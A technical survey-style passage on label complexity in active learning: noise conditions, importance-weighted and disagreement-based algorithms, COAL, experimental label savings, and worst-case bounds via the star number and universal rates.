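The lower bound depends on inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely, placed where they make learning hardest. Noise in practice may be milder, in ways that two standard conditions describe. Both assume that h* gives every input its more likely label.

Under Massart noise, also called bounded noise, the chance that a label differs from h*'s answer is at most some q < 1/2 at every input. In *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, Heinzler (2025) lists random classification noise as the special case in which this chance is the same at every input, as with the labeller who errs on 5 per cent of all requests.

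Massart noise removes the floor that stopped the region from shrinking. A hypothesis that differs from h* on a share r of inputs has an excess error of at least (1 − 2q)r. Every cut in the excess error therefore brings the candidates closer to h*, and the region keeps contracting. The label complexity is of order

θ · d · log(1/ε) / (1 − 2q)².

Noise multiplies the number of labels by 1/(1 − 2q)², which is 1.2 for q = 0.05, 2.8 for q = 0.2 and 25 for q = 0.4. For a threshold with q = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, the expression gives about 25 labels. The general bound gave 5,000 for the same best error rate of 5 per cent, because it also covers cases where the wrong labels are concentrated around the cut-off.

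Tsybakov noise lets labels come arbitrarily close to coin flips, but limits how many inputs have such labels. Let p(x) be the probability that x has the label +. The condition requires, for some constants μ and b and every t > 0,

P(|p(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ μ · tᵇ.

A large b means that few inputs are nearly undecided, and b = 0 puts no limit on how many are. The condition implies that a hypothesis with excess error ε differs from h* on at most a fraction aε^α of the inputs, where α = b/(1 + b) and a is a constant. Massart noise corresponds to α = 1.

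Dasgupta and colleagues used such a case in their experiments. With ν = 0.1, the probability of a + rose linearly from 0 at the point 0.3 to 1 at 0.7, so that b = 1 and α = 1/2. A threshold at distance r from 0.5 then has an excess error of only 2.5r². Being off by 0.063 adds one percentage point of error, and labels near 0.5 carry little information about exactly where the best threshold lies.

The rate follows from two steps:

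1. To compare h* with hypotheses at excess error ε, a learner looks only at inputs on which they differ, which have probability at most aε^α. The difference between their mistake rates in a sample of m examples varies by about √(aε^α/m). Bringing this down to ε takes about aε^α/ε² examples, which is also the number of labels a passive learner needs, apart from d and logarithms.
2. An active learner requests only the labels in the region of disagreement, a share of at most θ · aε^α.

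The product is θ · a² · ε^(2α−2), and with the factors for the class it becomes the bound that *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) quotes for disagreement-based methods:

a² · ε^(2α−2) · θ(aε^α) · d · log(1/ε).

The next table compares the growth in ε, leaving out θ, d, a and any extra logarithms.

| Noise | Passive | Active | Passive, ε = 0.0001 | Active, ε = 0.0001 |
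|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massart (α = 1) | 1/ε | log(1/ε) | 10,000 | 13 |
| Tsybakov, α = 1/2 | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Arbitrary, ν = 0.05 | ν/ε² | ν²/ε² | 5,000,000 | 250,000 |

The 2007 experiments agree with the first two rows. When learning thresholds with randomly flipped labels, the algorithm requested exponentially fewer labels than there were examples. When the noise was concentrated around the cut-off, it requested only polynomially fewer.

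Even mild noise greatly weakens the guarantee at ordinary sample sizes. Heinzler analyses a learner for thresholds that knows the input distribution and faces random classification noise at rate q, while an adversary may insert extra inputs. The learner abstains inside the region of disagreement and eliminates thresholds only after 16 ln T/(1 − 2q)² labels have fallen in the middle third of that region, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds and q = 0.05, it needs about 270 such labels before each elimination. The expected number of abstentions on genuine inputs is at most about 23,000, or 2.3 per cent of rounds. This bound grows like the square of ln T, so the percentage falls as the stream gets longer. By comparison, CAL would make only about 27 label requests on a noise-free stream of a million inputs.

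### What the guarantee promises

The agnostic guarantee bounds the learner's overall error by ν + ε. The proofs also show that every label the learner infers matches the prediction of h*. Heinzler calls a classifier "pointwise-competitive" if it matches h* on every input it answers. In the realizable case h* is always correct, but in the agnostic case it can be wrong, so the learner can infer a wrong label without querying the point.

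Suppose the labeller never makes a mistake, but the true rule gives + to numbers from 0.5 to 0.95 and − to all others. The class contains only thresholds, and the best one, 0.5, is wrong about every number above 0.95, so ν = 0.05. A learner such as A² at first requests labels everywhere and receives − for numbers above 0.95. These labels raise the measured error of the threshold 0.5, but the + labels between 0.5 and 0.95 raise the error of higher thresholds more. Eventually only thresholds near 0.5 remain. They all give + to numbers above 0.95, so the learner stops requesting labels there and predicts +. It makes about 50 mistakes in every 1,000 examples, which satisfies its guarantee.

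The learner's unqueried answers match h*, which is wrong on at most a share ν of all inputs. If the region of disagreement has probability Δ, the share of wrong answers among inputs outside it is therefore at most ν/(1 − Δ). With ν = 0.05 and Δ = 0.2, this is 6.25 per cent. But the bound is an average over all those inputs, so the mistakes could all fall on one recognisable kind of input, on which the learner would always be wrong.

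The learner also doesn't know ν. A² can sometimes choose a nearly optimal hypothesis with fewer labels than it would take to estimate that hypothesis's error rate, which Balcan and colleagues call "almost contradictory". This is possible because the candidates make the same errors outside the region of disagreement, so comparing them takes only labels from inside it. Measuring an error rate of 5 per cent with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 randomly chosen labels, compared with the 63 in the bound for finding the threshold. A learner would have to request some labels outside the region to discover that its candidates agree on a wrong answer, and neither A² nor the 2007 algorithm does that.

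## Running the rule without listing the hypotheses

In theory, A² keeps confidence bounds for every hypothesis in the candidate set, but no learner can do this in practice because the set is usually infinite. For linear separators and noise-free labels, CAL avoids the problem by solving two linear programs per example. With noisy labels, the learner needs an empirical risk minimiser, a routine that finds the separator that makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled examples.

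The hard part is choosing which labels the separator should contradict. If the best separator contradicts 50 of 1,000 labels, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to pick those 50, though no flat separator matches most of them. Straight lines can split 1,000 points in the plane in only about a million ways, and a computer can try them all. In 25 dimensions, flat separators can split 1,000 points in about 10⁵⁰ ways, which is too many to try. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues (2017) note in *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* that finding the classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard in most cases of interest, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every data set.

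Practical learners therefore fit approximately, and an approximate fit can cause lasting errors when the learner infers labels. In the 2007 algorithm, every new fit must agree with all the labels inferred so far. If the routine once misses a good hypothesis that labels x as +, the learner may infer − for x, and no later fit can return that hypothesis. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* describes this brittleness and adds that the stored labels are hard to reuse. For example, a team that collects labels with linear separators and later switches to decision trees cannot treat its data as a random sample.

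### Weighting each label by the chance of requesting it

Beygelzimer and colleagues keep the data reusable by randomizing the decision to request a label. Their framework, importance-weighted active learning, handles each new example x as follows.

1. The learner sets a probability p, using x and everything it has seen so far.
2. It flips a coin that comes up heads with probability p. On heads, it requests the label and stores the example with weight 1/p. On tails, it stores nothing.
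3. It fits a hypothesis to the stored examples, counting each mistake by its weight.

Suppose ten examples have arrived and a hypothesis h mislabels two of them, A and B, so its error rate on the ten is 20 per cent. The learner requests A's label with probability 0.5 and B's with probability 0.1. If it requests them, the mistake on A counts as 2 and the mistake on B as 10. The learner divides the total by ten to estimate h's error rate.

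| Labels requested | Probability | Estimated error of h |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.45 | 0% |
| A only | 0.45 | 20% |
| B only | 0.05 | 100% |
| Both | 0.05 | 120% |

The average over the coin flips is 9 + 5 + 6 = 20 per cent, which is h's actual error rate on the ten examples. The same holds for any number of examples. A mistake counts as 1/p with probability p and as nothing otherwise, so on average it counts as 1, just as in passive learning. The argument needs p to be above zero and the coin to be independent of the unseen label. Within those limits, the learner can choose any p and can base the choice on earlier labels.

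In Dasgupta's example of four clumps, the learner never requested a label from one of the small clumps, so it never found the better threshold. If it had kept p at 0.1 or more everywhere, it would have requested about a tenth of the labels in that clump and counted each of them ten times.

The table also shows that the estimate is noisy. It is zero 45 per cent of the time and at least 100 per cent a tenth of the time. Averaging over many examples reduces the noise, but slowly if p is small. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if p never falls below some p_min, the learner needs at most 2/p_min² times as many labels as a passive learner. For p_min = 0.1 the factor is 200, so the bound guarantees that the learner will converge but doesn't show that it needs fewer labels than a passive learner.

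To save labels, the learner sets p to the largest difference between two remaining candidates' losses on x, over both possible labels. A loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad a hypothesis's output is when the label is y. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yz)) before scaling, applies to hypotheses that output a score z whose sign is the predicted label. It falls smoothly as the score moves towards the correct label.

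With the 0–1 loss, p is 1 where candidates disagree and 0 elsewhere, which gives the disagreement rule. The logistic loss gives intermediate values. Suppose scores lie between −1 and 1, and the candidates' scores for x run from 0.2 to 0.6. Their losses differ by up to 0.16 if the label is + and by up to 0.24 if it is −, so p is 0.24 and the learner requests the label about a quarter of the time, even though every candidate predicts +. If the scores ran from −0.6 to 0.6, p would be 0.6.

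This choice of p limits the noise. When the learner compares two candidates, a requested label changes the comparison by the difference in their losses divided by p. Because p is at least as large as that difference, one label can never shift the comparison by more than 1. The learner drops a candidate when its estimated loss is too far above the lowest estimated loss. For linear separators of bounded length and a convex loss such as the logistic, the conditions for keeping a candidate are convex constraints, so the learner finds the range of scores by solving convex programs, without listing the candidates.

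After T examples, the loss of the learner's hypothesis exceeds the lowest loss in the class, L*, by an amount of the same order as for a passive learner with T labels. The expected number of requests is at most of order

θ · K · (L*T + √(T ln(|H|T/δ))),

where θ is a version of the disagreement coefficient for general losses and K depends on the shape of the loss. Without noise, the first term vanishes and the count grows like √T, so the proof gives a polynomial saving in place of CAL's exponential one.

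### The best hypothesis against its best opponent

The 2009 algorithm still keeps a candidate set, though only as a list of constraints. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* gives a 2010 algorithm that keeps no candidate set. For each new example x, the learner does the following.

1. It finds the hypothesis h with the lowest weighted error on the stored labels, searching the whole class.
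2. It finds h′, the hypothesis with the lowest weighted error among those that give x the opposite label from h.
3. It computes the gap G, the weighted error of h′ minus that of h.
4. If G is small, it requests the label. Otherwise, it requests the label with a probability p that falls as G grows.

The learner fits h′ under one constraint, the label of x, and drops that constraint before the next example arrives. Because it never infers a label, an approximate fit at one example does not constrain later fits. At the end, it returns the hypothesis with the lowest weighted error in the whole class.

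With the settings used in the paper's experiments, p for the k-th example is the solution of

G = √(c/p) + c/p, where c = 8 ln k/(k − 1),

and p is 1 if the gap is too small for a solution below 1.

| Examples seen | Gap G | Chance of a request | Weight of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 points | 100% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 20 points | 25% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 50 points | 5.5% | 18 |
| 100,000 | 5 points | 40% | 2.5 |
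| 100,000 | 20 points | 3.2% | 32 |

A gap of 20 points after 100,000 examples is much stronger evidence against the opposite label than the same gap after 10,000, so the learner checks less often.

The proof shows that large weights, such as 18 or 32, don't affect the comparison between h* and hₙ, the hypothesis the learner returns. With high probability, every example on which the two differ had p of at least 1/2, so none of those labels has a weight above 2. Suppose that some such example had a smaller p. The gap was then large, so every hypothesis that gave this example the less favoured label had a much higher weighted error than the best one. With high probability, h* was not among them, because its estimated error stays close to the lowest. Since hₙ labels the example differently from h*, hₙ was among them. Its weighted error would then still be higher than that of h* at the end, so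 the learner, which returns the hypothesis with the lowest weighted error, would not have returned hₙ.

The error guarantee matches that of a passive learner with the same number of examples, up to constants. The expected number of requests over n examples is at most about 2θνn plus a term of order θ√(n ln n), leaving out the dependence on the class. For a threshold with ν = 0.05, the linear term alone allows requests for 20 per cent of the examples. Without noise, the count again grows like √n. The 2007 algorithm has a better, logarithmic rate, but only because it uses the constrained fits that are hard to carry out.

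### Lower probabilities inside the region

Both of these algorithms request nearly every label on which two good classifiers disagree. Active Cover, an algorithm from 2015, looks for smaller request probabilities that still allow it to compare classifiers reliably. It requests labels only inside the region of disagreement, where it minimises the overall chance of a request, subject to a limit on the noise in comparing each good classifier with the current best.

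The saving comes from classifiers that differ from the current best on very few inputs. Suppose classifier f differs from it on 10 per cent of inputs, and a hundred other classifiers each differ from it on a separate 0.1 per cent, so the region of disagreement covers 20 per cent of inputs. When the learner compares a classifier with the current best, each example adds noise with a variance of up to the share of inputs on which the two differ, divided by p, the probability of requesting a label on those inputs. This limit is 0.1 for f when p = 1, and 0.1 for each of the others when p = 0.01. If a variance of 0.1 is acceptable, the learner can request every label where f differs from the current best and only one in a hundred in the rest of the region. It then requests labels for 10.1 per cent of inputs instead of 20, ignoring the extra precision needed to make a hundred comparisons at once.

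There may be infinitely many good classifiers, each with its own noise limit, so the algorithm cannot list every limit. It keeps a short list of classifiers, called the cover, and uses a fitting routine to search for a classifier whose limit the current probabilities p violate. When it finds one, it adds that classifier to the cover or increases its weight, which raises p on the inputs where the classifier disagrees with the current best one. The cover stays small because one classifier can stand in for many that disagree with the current best on the same inputs.

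*Active Learning with Disagreement Graphs* (Cortes, De Salvo and colleagues, 2019) keeps the probabilities of the 2009 algorithm but changes the rule for dropping candidates. Its disagreement graph records the average difference in loss between every pair of hypotheses, using for each example the label that makes the difference larger. A learner can estimate these averages from unlabelled examples. Two hypotheses that mostly agree have similar losses, so random labels cause less variation in the estimated difference between them, and a smaller gap is enough to show that one is worse.

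In their version, the 2009 algorithm keeps any candidate whose estimated loss is within 2Δ of the lowest, where Δ is a confidence margin that shrinks like 1/√t. The new rule replaces 2Δ with (1 + D)Δ, where D is the candidate's average disagreement with the current best. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, Δ is about 0.085. If a candidate disagrees with the current best by 0.3 on average and has an estimated loss 0.14 higher, the algorithm keeps it under the old threshold of 0.17 but removes it under the new one of 0.11. If the returned hypothesis nearly always agrees with h*, the new rule halves the bound on its excess loss, so reaching a given bound takes only about a quarter as many examples.

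This method does list its hypotheses, and the list has to be finite. At a fixed resolution, the list grows exponentially with the number of input features. Cortes and colleagues therefore add a variant that starts with a coarse list and, whenever it drops hypotheses, draws new ones near the current best. The lowest error rate on the list can then fall during the run, whereas in most earlier methods it is fixed from the start.

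### Regression in place of counting errors

Krishnamurthy and colleagues avoid the NP-hard fit by having the learner predict the cost of giving each label to x and then choose the label with the lowest predicted cost. Their method, COAL (Cost Overlapped Active Learning), is for problems with K labels in which some mistakes have higher costs than others. It fits the predictions by minimising squared error, which for linear functions is ordinary least squares and has an exact solution.

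For each label, COAL finds the lowest and highest costs predicted by any function that fits the past data nearly as well as the best one. Suppose the ranges for a news article are 0.1 to 0.3 for "sport", 0.2 to 0.6 for "business" and 0.7 to 0.95 for "weather". "Weather" cannot be the lowest-cost label, because even its lowest cost is above the highest cost for "sport". COAL therefore asks the labeller only for the costs of "sport" and "business". A rule based only on the width of the range would also ask about "weather", whose range is wider than that of "sport". At the i-th example, COAL also skips any label whose range is narrower than 1/√i, since its cost is already known well enough.

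Computing the top of a range means finding the function that comes closest to predicting a cost of 1 for x while still fitting the past data. COAL solves this approximately through a series of weighted least-squares fits. The number of fits over n examples grows like n⁵, leaving out other factors, so a run of 1,000 examples would take on the order of 10¹⁵ fits. This is polynomial time, but far too slow to use. For their experiments, Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced the search with a shortcut that estimates how much weight a made-up example at x, with cost 0 or 1, could have before the fit to the real data became noticeably worse. The resulting shift in the prediction gives an approximate end of the range.

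The guarantee assumes that some function in the class gives the exact expected cost of every label on every input, though individual costs may be noisy. The 2009 and 2010 algorithms do not need this assumption. When it holds and the best label's expected cost is always lower than any other's by at least some fixed margin, a form of Massart noise, the number of requests grows like log n if the relevant disagreement coefficients are bounded. Without a margin, the guarantee gives little or no improvement over passive learning.

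### Labels saved in experiments

The experiments date from 2009 to 2019, and most compare an active learner with a passive one that uses the same kind of model.

| Method | Data | Result against passive learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, linear model, logistic loss | 2,000 images of handwritten 3s and 5s | Similar test error with under a third of the labels |
| 2009, ten decision trees | Same images | Equal performance with 65.6% of the labels |
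| 2010, decision trees | 4,000 images of 3s and 5s | Minimal saving |
| 2010, decision trees | 60,000 images of all ten digits | Moderate saving |
| 2010, decision trees | 5,000 records from KDDCUP99, a network intrusion data set | Substantial saving, even with few labels |
| 2017, COAL | Two subsets of ImageNet and a set of Reuters news stories | Similar test cost with 8 to 32 times fewer cost requests |
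| 2017, COAL | Part-of-speech tagging | Minimal saving |

The task of telling a handwritten 3 from a 5 appears three times in the table with three different outcomes, so the saving depends on the model as well as the data. In the 2009 test with trees, the learner trained ten trees on the first 200 images and set p to 1 where any two disagreed and 0.1 elsewhere. It ended up using 65.6 per cent of the labels, so the trees must have disagreed on more than half of the remaining images. Small trees trained on 200 examples disagree on far more images than linear models do, and the learner saves few labels when the region of disagreement is large.

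The 2010 results fit the label bound. The KDDCUP99 problem is much less noisy than telling 3s from 5s, so its linear term 2θνn is small. On the digit tasks, the active learner seemed to need an initial phase in which it did no better than random sampling. The theory predicts this too, since the disagreement coefficient can be large while the remaining hypotheses are still far from h*.

COAL's savings are the largest in the table, but they depend on how requests are counted. The factor of 8 to 32 counts each label's cost as a separate request. COAL tends to ask about a few labels on most examples, so if the main effort is reading the article, the factor falls to between 2 and 16. On the Reuters data, which has about 781,000 stories and 103 topics, COAL made requests about as often as a passive learner for the first 256,000 requests. This happened because new words kept appearing, and a linear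 model can predict almost any cost for a story containing a word it has not seen before.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also ran two simplified versions of COAL, one that asked about all labels or none and one that asked about every label with a wide cost range. On the larger ImageNet subset, neither did much better than passive learning. On the Reuters data, only the all-or-none version did better, and only slightly. Most of COAL's advantage therefore came from ignoring labels that could not have the lowest cost.

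These comparisons somewhat overstate how well every method performs, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues chose the learning rate for each setting by its performance on test data, which a project short of labels can't do. In the tagging tasks, each cost came from a computation that completed the rest of the sentence after a given choice and counted the errors, not from labeling by hand. COAL needed about a quarter as many of these computations on named entities in Wikipedia text, but saved almost nothing on parts of speech.

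Cortes and colleagues report that their two algorithms had better test performance than the 2009 algorithm on multiple data sets when all three were given the same number of labels. The 2009 algorithm is a harder baseline than passive learning.

The savings in these tests may be very different for a large network that learns its own features from the labels. The 2009 and 2010 tests reduced each image to 25 or 40 numbers before learning began, and used linear models or single decision trees. COAL used features from a neural network for ImageNet, but the part that learned from the requested costs was still linear.

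### What survives gradient descent on a surrogate loss

Large models learn by gradient descent, which changes a model's weights in small steps to reduce a loss. The 0–1 loss doesn't work for this because a small step usually changes no predictions. Practitioners instead minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss.

Importance weighting is affected least by this change. The weighted estimates stay unbiased whatever the fitting routine does, because that depends only on the recorded probabilities and the coin flips. A team can therefore estimate the 0–1 error of a neural network from stored labels held out of the network's training, even if linear models guided their collection. But the estimate will be very noisy if the network makes mistakes where p was tiny.

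A learner can converge to the lowest surrogate loss without converging to the fewest errors. Suppose three quarters of inputs are at 0.1 and always +, and the rest are at 1 and always −. The model gives an input x the score wx, and w is its only parameter. Any positive w gives + to everything and errs on 25 per cent of inputs. The logistic loss is lowest at about w = −1.64, which gives − to everything and errs on 75 per cent. The inputs at 1 have scores ten times as large, so errors on them add much more to the loss. An active learner that converges to this w still meets its guarantee for the logistic loss. A passive learner would converge to the same w, and more labels would not help either of them.

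The bounds on the number of requests weaken too. The factor K in the 2009 bound is 1 for the 0–1 loss, but for the logistic loss with scores between −B and B it can be as large as 1 + e^B, which is 3.7 for B = 1 and 149 for B = 5. For the hinge loss, another common surrogate, K is infinite, so the bound gives no limit. Cortes and colleagues point out that large values of K can make the bound uninformative. With θ = 2, B = 2 and a lowest loss of 0.05, the linear term is 4θK × 0.05, or 3.4 requests per example, when the learner can make at most one. They prove a bound that replaces K and the old θ with a single coefficient, which is never larger than their product.

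According to *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, the 2010 algorithm remains "safe" with heuristic fitting, meaning that it eventually converges to the same solution as passive learning. The experiments with decision trees relied on this. The program found h′ by changing the label of the leaf containing x in the current tree. If a quite different tree would have fitted the data better, the program overestimates the gap and sets p too low. The estimates are still unbiased, but their noise is no longer controlled, because the proof that the important weights stay below 2 depends on using the best possible h′. Convergence may therefore be much slower than the theorem guarantees.

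A floor under p limits that noise but also forces the learner to request a minimum fraction of the labels. The 2009 experiment with trees used a floor of 0.1, so the learner had to request at least a tenth of all labels, or 100,000 for a million examples. This rules out the exponential saving, however easy the problem is.

CAL and the 2007 algorithm lose more, because the guarantees for their inferred labels depend on exact fits. Apart from one further approximation, the ranges that COAL's shortcut computes lie inside the exact ones, so the learner asks for labels less often than the theory requires and may rule out the label with the lowest cost. The theory also assumes that the average of any two functions in the class is in the class. Linear functions satisfy this, but in general a neural network of fixed size can't reproduce the average of two others, so COAL's guarantees don't extend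 to a network trained end to end.

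## What active learning can save in the worst case

Approximate fits and loose bounds explain part of the uneven savings in the experiments with COAL and the earlier methods. But on some problems no learner can save many labels, even with unlimited computing power and the best possible choice of which labels to request.

### A target that may be empty

Dasgupta's hard case extends the earlier example of an interval hidden in one of many short stretches, because the target may now also be empty. Divide the line into 50 stretches that each hold 2 per cent of the data, and let ε be just under 1 per cent. The true rule either gives − to everything, which makes it an empty interval, or gives + on exactly one stretch. The learner knows all this and can request the label of any input. It still has to ask about nearly every stretch:

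1. Suppose the true interval is empty. Every answer is −, and the learner eventually stops and returns a classifier.
2. Suppose it stopped without asking about one of the stretches. If the true rule had been + on that stretch alone, the answers would have been the same, and so would the classifier.
3. The two rules differ on 2 per cent of inputs, so no classifier can be within 1 per cent of both. The learner fails on one of them.

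A learner that never fails therefore makes 50 requests. Allowing a failure probability of δ reduces this number only slightly. If the positive stretch is chosen at random, q requests include it with probability at most q/50, so q must be at least 50(1 − 2δ), which is 45 for δ = 0.05.

Six yes-or-no answers could identify one of the 51 possible rules if each answer ruled out half of the remaining rules, but a − label rules out only one. This difficulty is specific to label requests. A learner that could ask for an example its current rule gets wrong would find the interval at once.

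A passive learner needs 148 random labels for a 95 per cent chance that at least one falls in a given stretch. The active learner needs about a third as many, and this ratio stays the same as ε shrinks because halving ε doubles both numbers.

Flat separators have the same problem. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) repeats Dasgupta's 2004 argument that a straight line can separate any one of n points on a circle from the rest, so a learner that wants every label has to request all n. The points can all lie on one short arc, so the bound holds even if the lines all have nearly the same direction. Decision trees with only two tests are no easier to learn. If the inputs are the points (i, −i), the tree that gives + when the first coordinate is at least 3 and the second is at least −3 gives + only to (3, −3).

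### The star number

Each of these examples has a central rule and, for each of many inputs, a neighbouring rule that differs from it only on that input. Hanneke and Yang use the star number s of a class to measure how large such an arrangement can get. It is the largest number of inputs x₁, ..., xₛ for which the class contains hypotheses h₀, h₁, ..., hₛ such that each hᵢ with i ≥ 1 differs from h₀ on xᵢ and on none of the other listed inputs. If arrangements of every size exist, s is infinite.

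For thresholds, s = 2. The threshold 0.5 labels 0.4 as − and 0.6 as +. Moving it to 0.3 changes only the label of 0.4, and moving it to 0.7 changes only the label of 0.6. With three numbers, moving the threshold can change a single label only for the nearest number on each side, so at least one of the three labels can't be changed alone. For intervals, s is infinite, because if an interval contains none of n numbers, replacing it with a tiny interval around any one of them changes only that number's label. By the circle argument, s is also infinite for linear separators in two or more dimensions.

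The star number is never smaller than the VC dimension d, since a class that can label a set of inputs in every possible way can also change any one label and keep the rest. It can be much larger, because a star of s inputs needs only s + 1 labellings, while the VC dimension requires all 2ᵈ. For example, lines in the plane have d = 3 but an infinite star number.

Any star can play the part of the 50 stretches if the data put equal probability on about min(s, 1/ε) of its inputs. In the realizable case, for an infinite class and leaving out constants, Hanneke and Yang's bounds on the number of labels for the worst distribution and target are

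at least min(s, 1/ε) + d + log(1/ε), and at most min(s, d/ε) · log(1/ε).

For thresholds, both expressions grow like log(1/ε). For intervals, both grow like 1/ε, ignoring the logarithm. Since passive learning needs about d/ε labels, active learning is sure to help when s is well below d/ε. With d = 10 and s = 100, the upper bound at ε = 0.01 is about 660 labels, compared with 1,000 for a passive learner. At ε = 0.0001, the bound is about 1,300 labels, compared with 100,000.

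CAL already comes close to the upper bound when s is finite. Dropping any one example from a version space compression set must let in a hypothesis that gets that example wrong and the others right, or the set would not be the smallest. The set is therefore a star around h*, and it has at most s members. By the leave-one-out argument, the chance that CAL requests a label after m examples is then at most s/(m + 1), and its expected number of requests over m examples is at most

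s · (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m).

For thresholds and 1,000 examples this gives 15.0, compared with the exact figure of 13.6.

The largest value θ can take is also s, which it reaches when the inputs of a star are equally likely. Hanneke and Yang show that almost all the other measures in the literature have the same worst-case value, including the version space compression set size and Dasgupta's splitting index, which describes how many pairs of distant hypotheses a well-chosen question can separate. The choice between these measures therefore matters only when something is known about the distribution or the target.

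The two bounds do not always meet. A decision stump compares one feature with a cut-off, such as "temperature at least 38 degrees". For stumps on D features and n inputs to label, Hanneke and Yang's lower bound is of order D + log n and their upper bound is of order D log n. The upper bound corresponds to a separate binary search along each feature. The algorithm of Black and colleagues searches along all features at once. A constant number of label requests either rules out a feature or removes a constant fraction of the remaining inputs, so the total is of order D + log n. For 100 features and a million inputs, that is about 120 requests instead of 2,000, ignoring constant factors. In Dasgupta's terms, this algorithm is an aggressive learner.

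### Why some noise helps active learning

With perfect labels, active learning has no worst-case advantage for intervals or lines beyond constant and logarithmic factors. Hanneke and Yang found that under Tsybakov noise, active learning needs fewer labels than passive learning for every class of finite VC dimension, except at the extreme values of the noise parameter α.

Older bounds did not show this. For intervals, θ(aε^α) can be as large as 1/(aε^α). Substituting that into the bound a²ε^(2α−2)θd for disagreement-based methods gives the passive rate, daε^(α−2).

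Hanneke and Yang's method combines CAL with Kääriäinen's idea of repeatedly requesting labels for the same input, or for inputs that the hypotheses hardly distinguish from it, until one label has a clear majority. The learner can then treat the majority label as correct. On its own, this idea wastes labels on inputs whose labels are almost evenly split. If an input is + 51 per cent of the time, finding the majority takes around 1/0.01² = 10,000 requests. Yet if a tenth of all inputs are like this, getting every one of them wrong adds only 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. The combined method estimates how noisy the labels are and stops early on inputs where a mistake would add little to the error rate.

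A rough count shows how much this saves. Consider the inputs whose more common label has probability about 1/2 + t.

1. A mistake on such an input adds only 2t to the error rate there. The learner can therefore afford to be wrong on a share of about ε/t of them, which takes about dt/ε examples to achieve, not d/ε.
2. By the Tsybakov condition, a share of order tᵇ of the examples has this noise level.
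3. Each of those takes about 1/t² requests.

The product is dtᵇ⁻¹/ε. If b is at least 1, it is at most of order d/ε. If b is below 1, it grows as t shrinks, but the learner can ignore all inputs with t below ε^(1/(1+b)), because mistakes on them total at most order ε. At that threshold, the product is dε^(2α−2), where α = b/(1 + b). So for classes with an infinite star number, the number of labels grows like the larger of 1/ε and (1/ε)^(2−2α), which is slower than the passive rate of (1/ε)^(2−α) for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

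For intervals with α = 1/2 and ε = 0.0001, ignoring d and constants, the figure for passive learning and the old bound for active learning are both 1,000,000 labels, and the new active bound is 10,000.

When b is at most 1, all classes of the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels, regardless of their star numbers. Searching for a rare + label still takes about 1/ε label requests, but resolving the noisy inputs takes at least as many. When b is greater than 1, there is less noise, and the number of labels needed also depends on the star number.

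The result depends on Tsybakov's condition holding as stated. Many proofs use only its consequence that a hypothesis with small excess error is close to h*. For passive learners the two assumptions are equivalent up to a logarithmic factor, but Hanneke and Yang show that active learners may need significantly more labels under the weaker one. Hanneke and Yang bound only the number of labels. They leave open how many unlabelled examples are necessary, and expect their methods to use a great many.

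### A fixed target and a growing budget

In a worst-case bound, the hard target can change with the labelling budget. With 1,000 labels it is an interval covering about a thousandth of the data, and with 10,000 labels about a ten-thousandth. In a real problem, the target stays the same as the number of labels grows.

Suppose the true interval covers a share w of the data. A learner with n labels can spend half of them looking for a + at random and the other half on the two binary searches described earlier. If it finds no +, it returns the empty interval. Its expected error is at most

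w(1 − w)^(n/2) + 2 · 2^(−n/4).

Both terms fall exponentially in n at a rate that depends on w, although the worst-case error for intervals falls only like 1/n. For w = 0.001, halving the first term takes almost 1,400 additional labels. With 100 labels, this learner will probably still return the empty interval.

If the true interval is empty, the same learner is right from the start but cannot verify this. *Activized Learning* credits Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan (2010) with distinguishing between finding a good classifier and verifying that it is good. They call a learner self-verifying if it decides for itself how many labels it needs to reach a given accuracy. For some targets, such as the empty interval, no self-verifying learner can beat passive learning. But they proved that if the learner only has to return a good classifier, then for any class of finite VC dimension, any known input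 distribution and any passive algorithm, some active algorithm eventually needs fewer labels than the passive one for every nontrivial target.

Hanneke's 2012 version of *Activized Learning* removed the need to know the distribution. Its method converts a passive algorithm into an active one by giving the passive algorithm a larger sample, in which the active learner has inferred many of the labels. CAL can also provide such a sample, but when the target is an empty interval, it never infers any labels. The 2012 method goes beyond CAL by testing an input x together with other randomly chosen inputs.

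Suppose every label so far is −, so a tiny interval could still surround x. For another random input x′, the surviving intervals can give + to x or to x′, but they can give + to both only if no known − lies between them, which becomes rare as labels accumulate. The surviving intervals can therefore rarely label the pair in all four ways, so the method infers the label of x instead of requesting it. If x were +, almost no other input could also be +, whereas if x is −, almost every other input could still have either label. The method infers − because that label leaves more possibilities open.

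That inference can be wrong, unlike CAL's inferences in the realizable case. The method gives up certainty in exchange for a learning curve that eventually falls faster. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) describes the result as an error that shrinks faster than 1/n for every class of finite VC dimension and every realizable distribution, which no passive algorithm can achieve. A project with 500 labels may still see no gain, because the number of labels at which the advantage begins depends on the unknown target.

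Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Rates for Active Learning*, determined how fast the error can fall for every class in the realizable case. A rate is universal if it holds for each distribution with constants that may depend on that distribution, as the constants for the interval depend on w. They assume that the learner fixes the number of unlabelled examples in advance, but the number may be as large as it likes. Four outcomes are possible:

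| Example of a class | Best active rate | Best passive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on whole numbers | As fast as desired | e⁻ⁿ |
| Thresholds or intervals on the real line | e⁻ⁿ | 1/n |
| Linear separators in two or more dimensions | Faster than 1/n, but by as little as one cares to name | 1/n |
| All possible classifiers | As slow as one cares to name | As slow as one cares to name |

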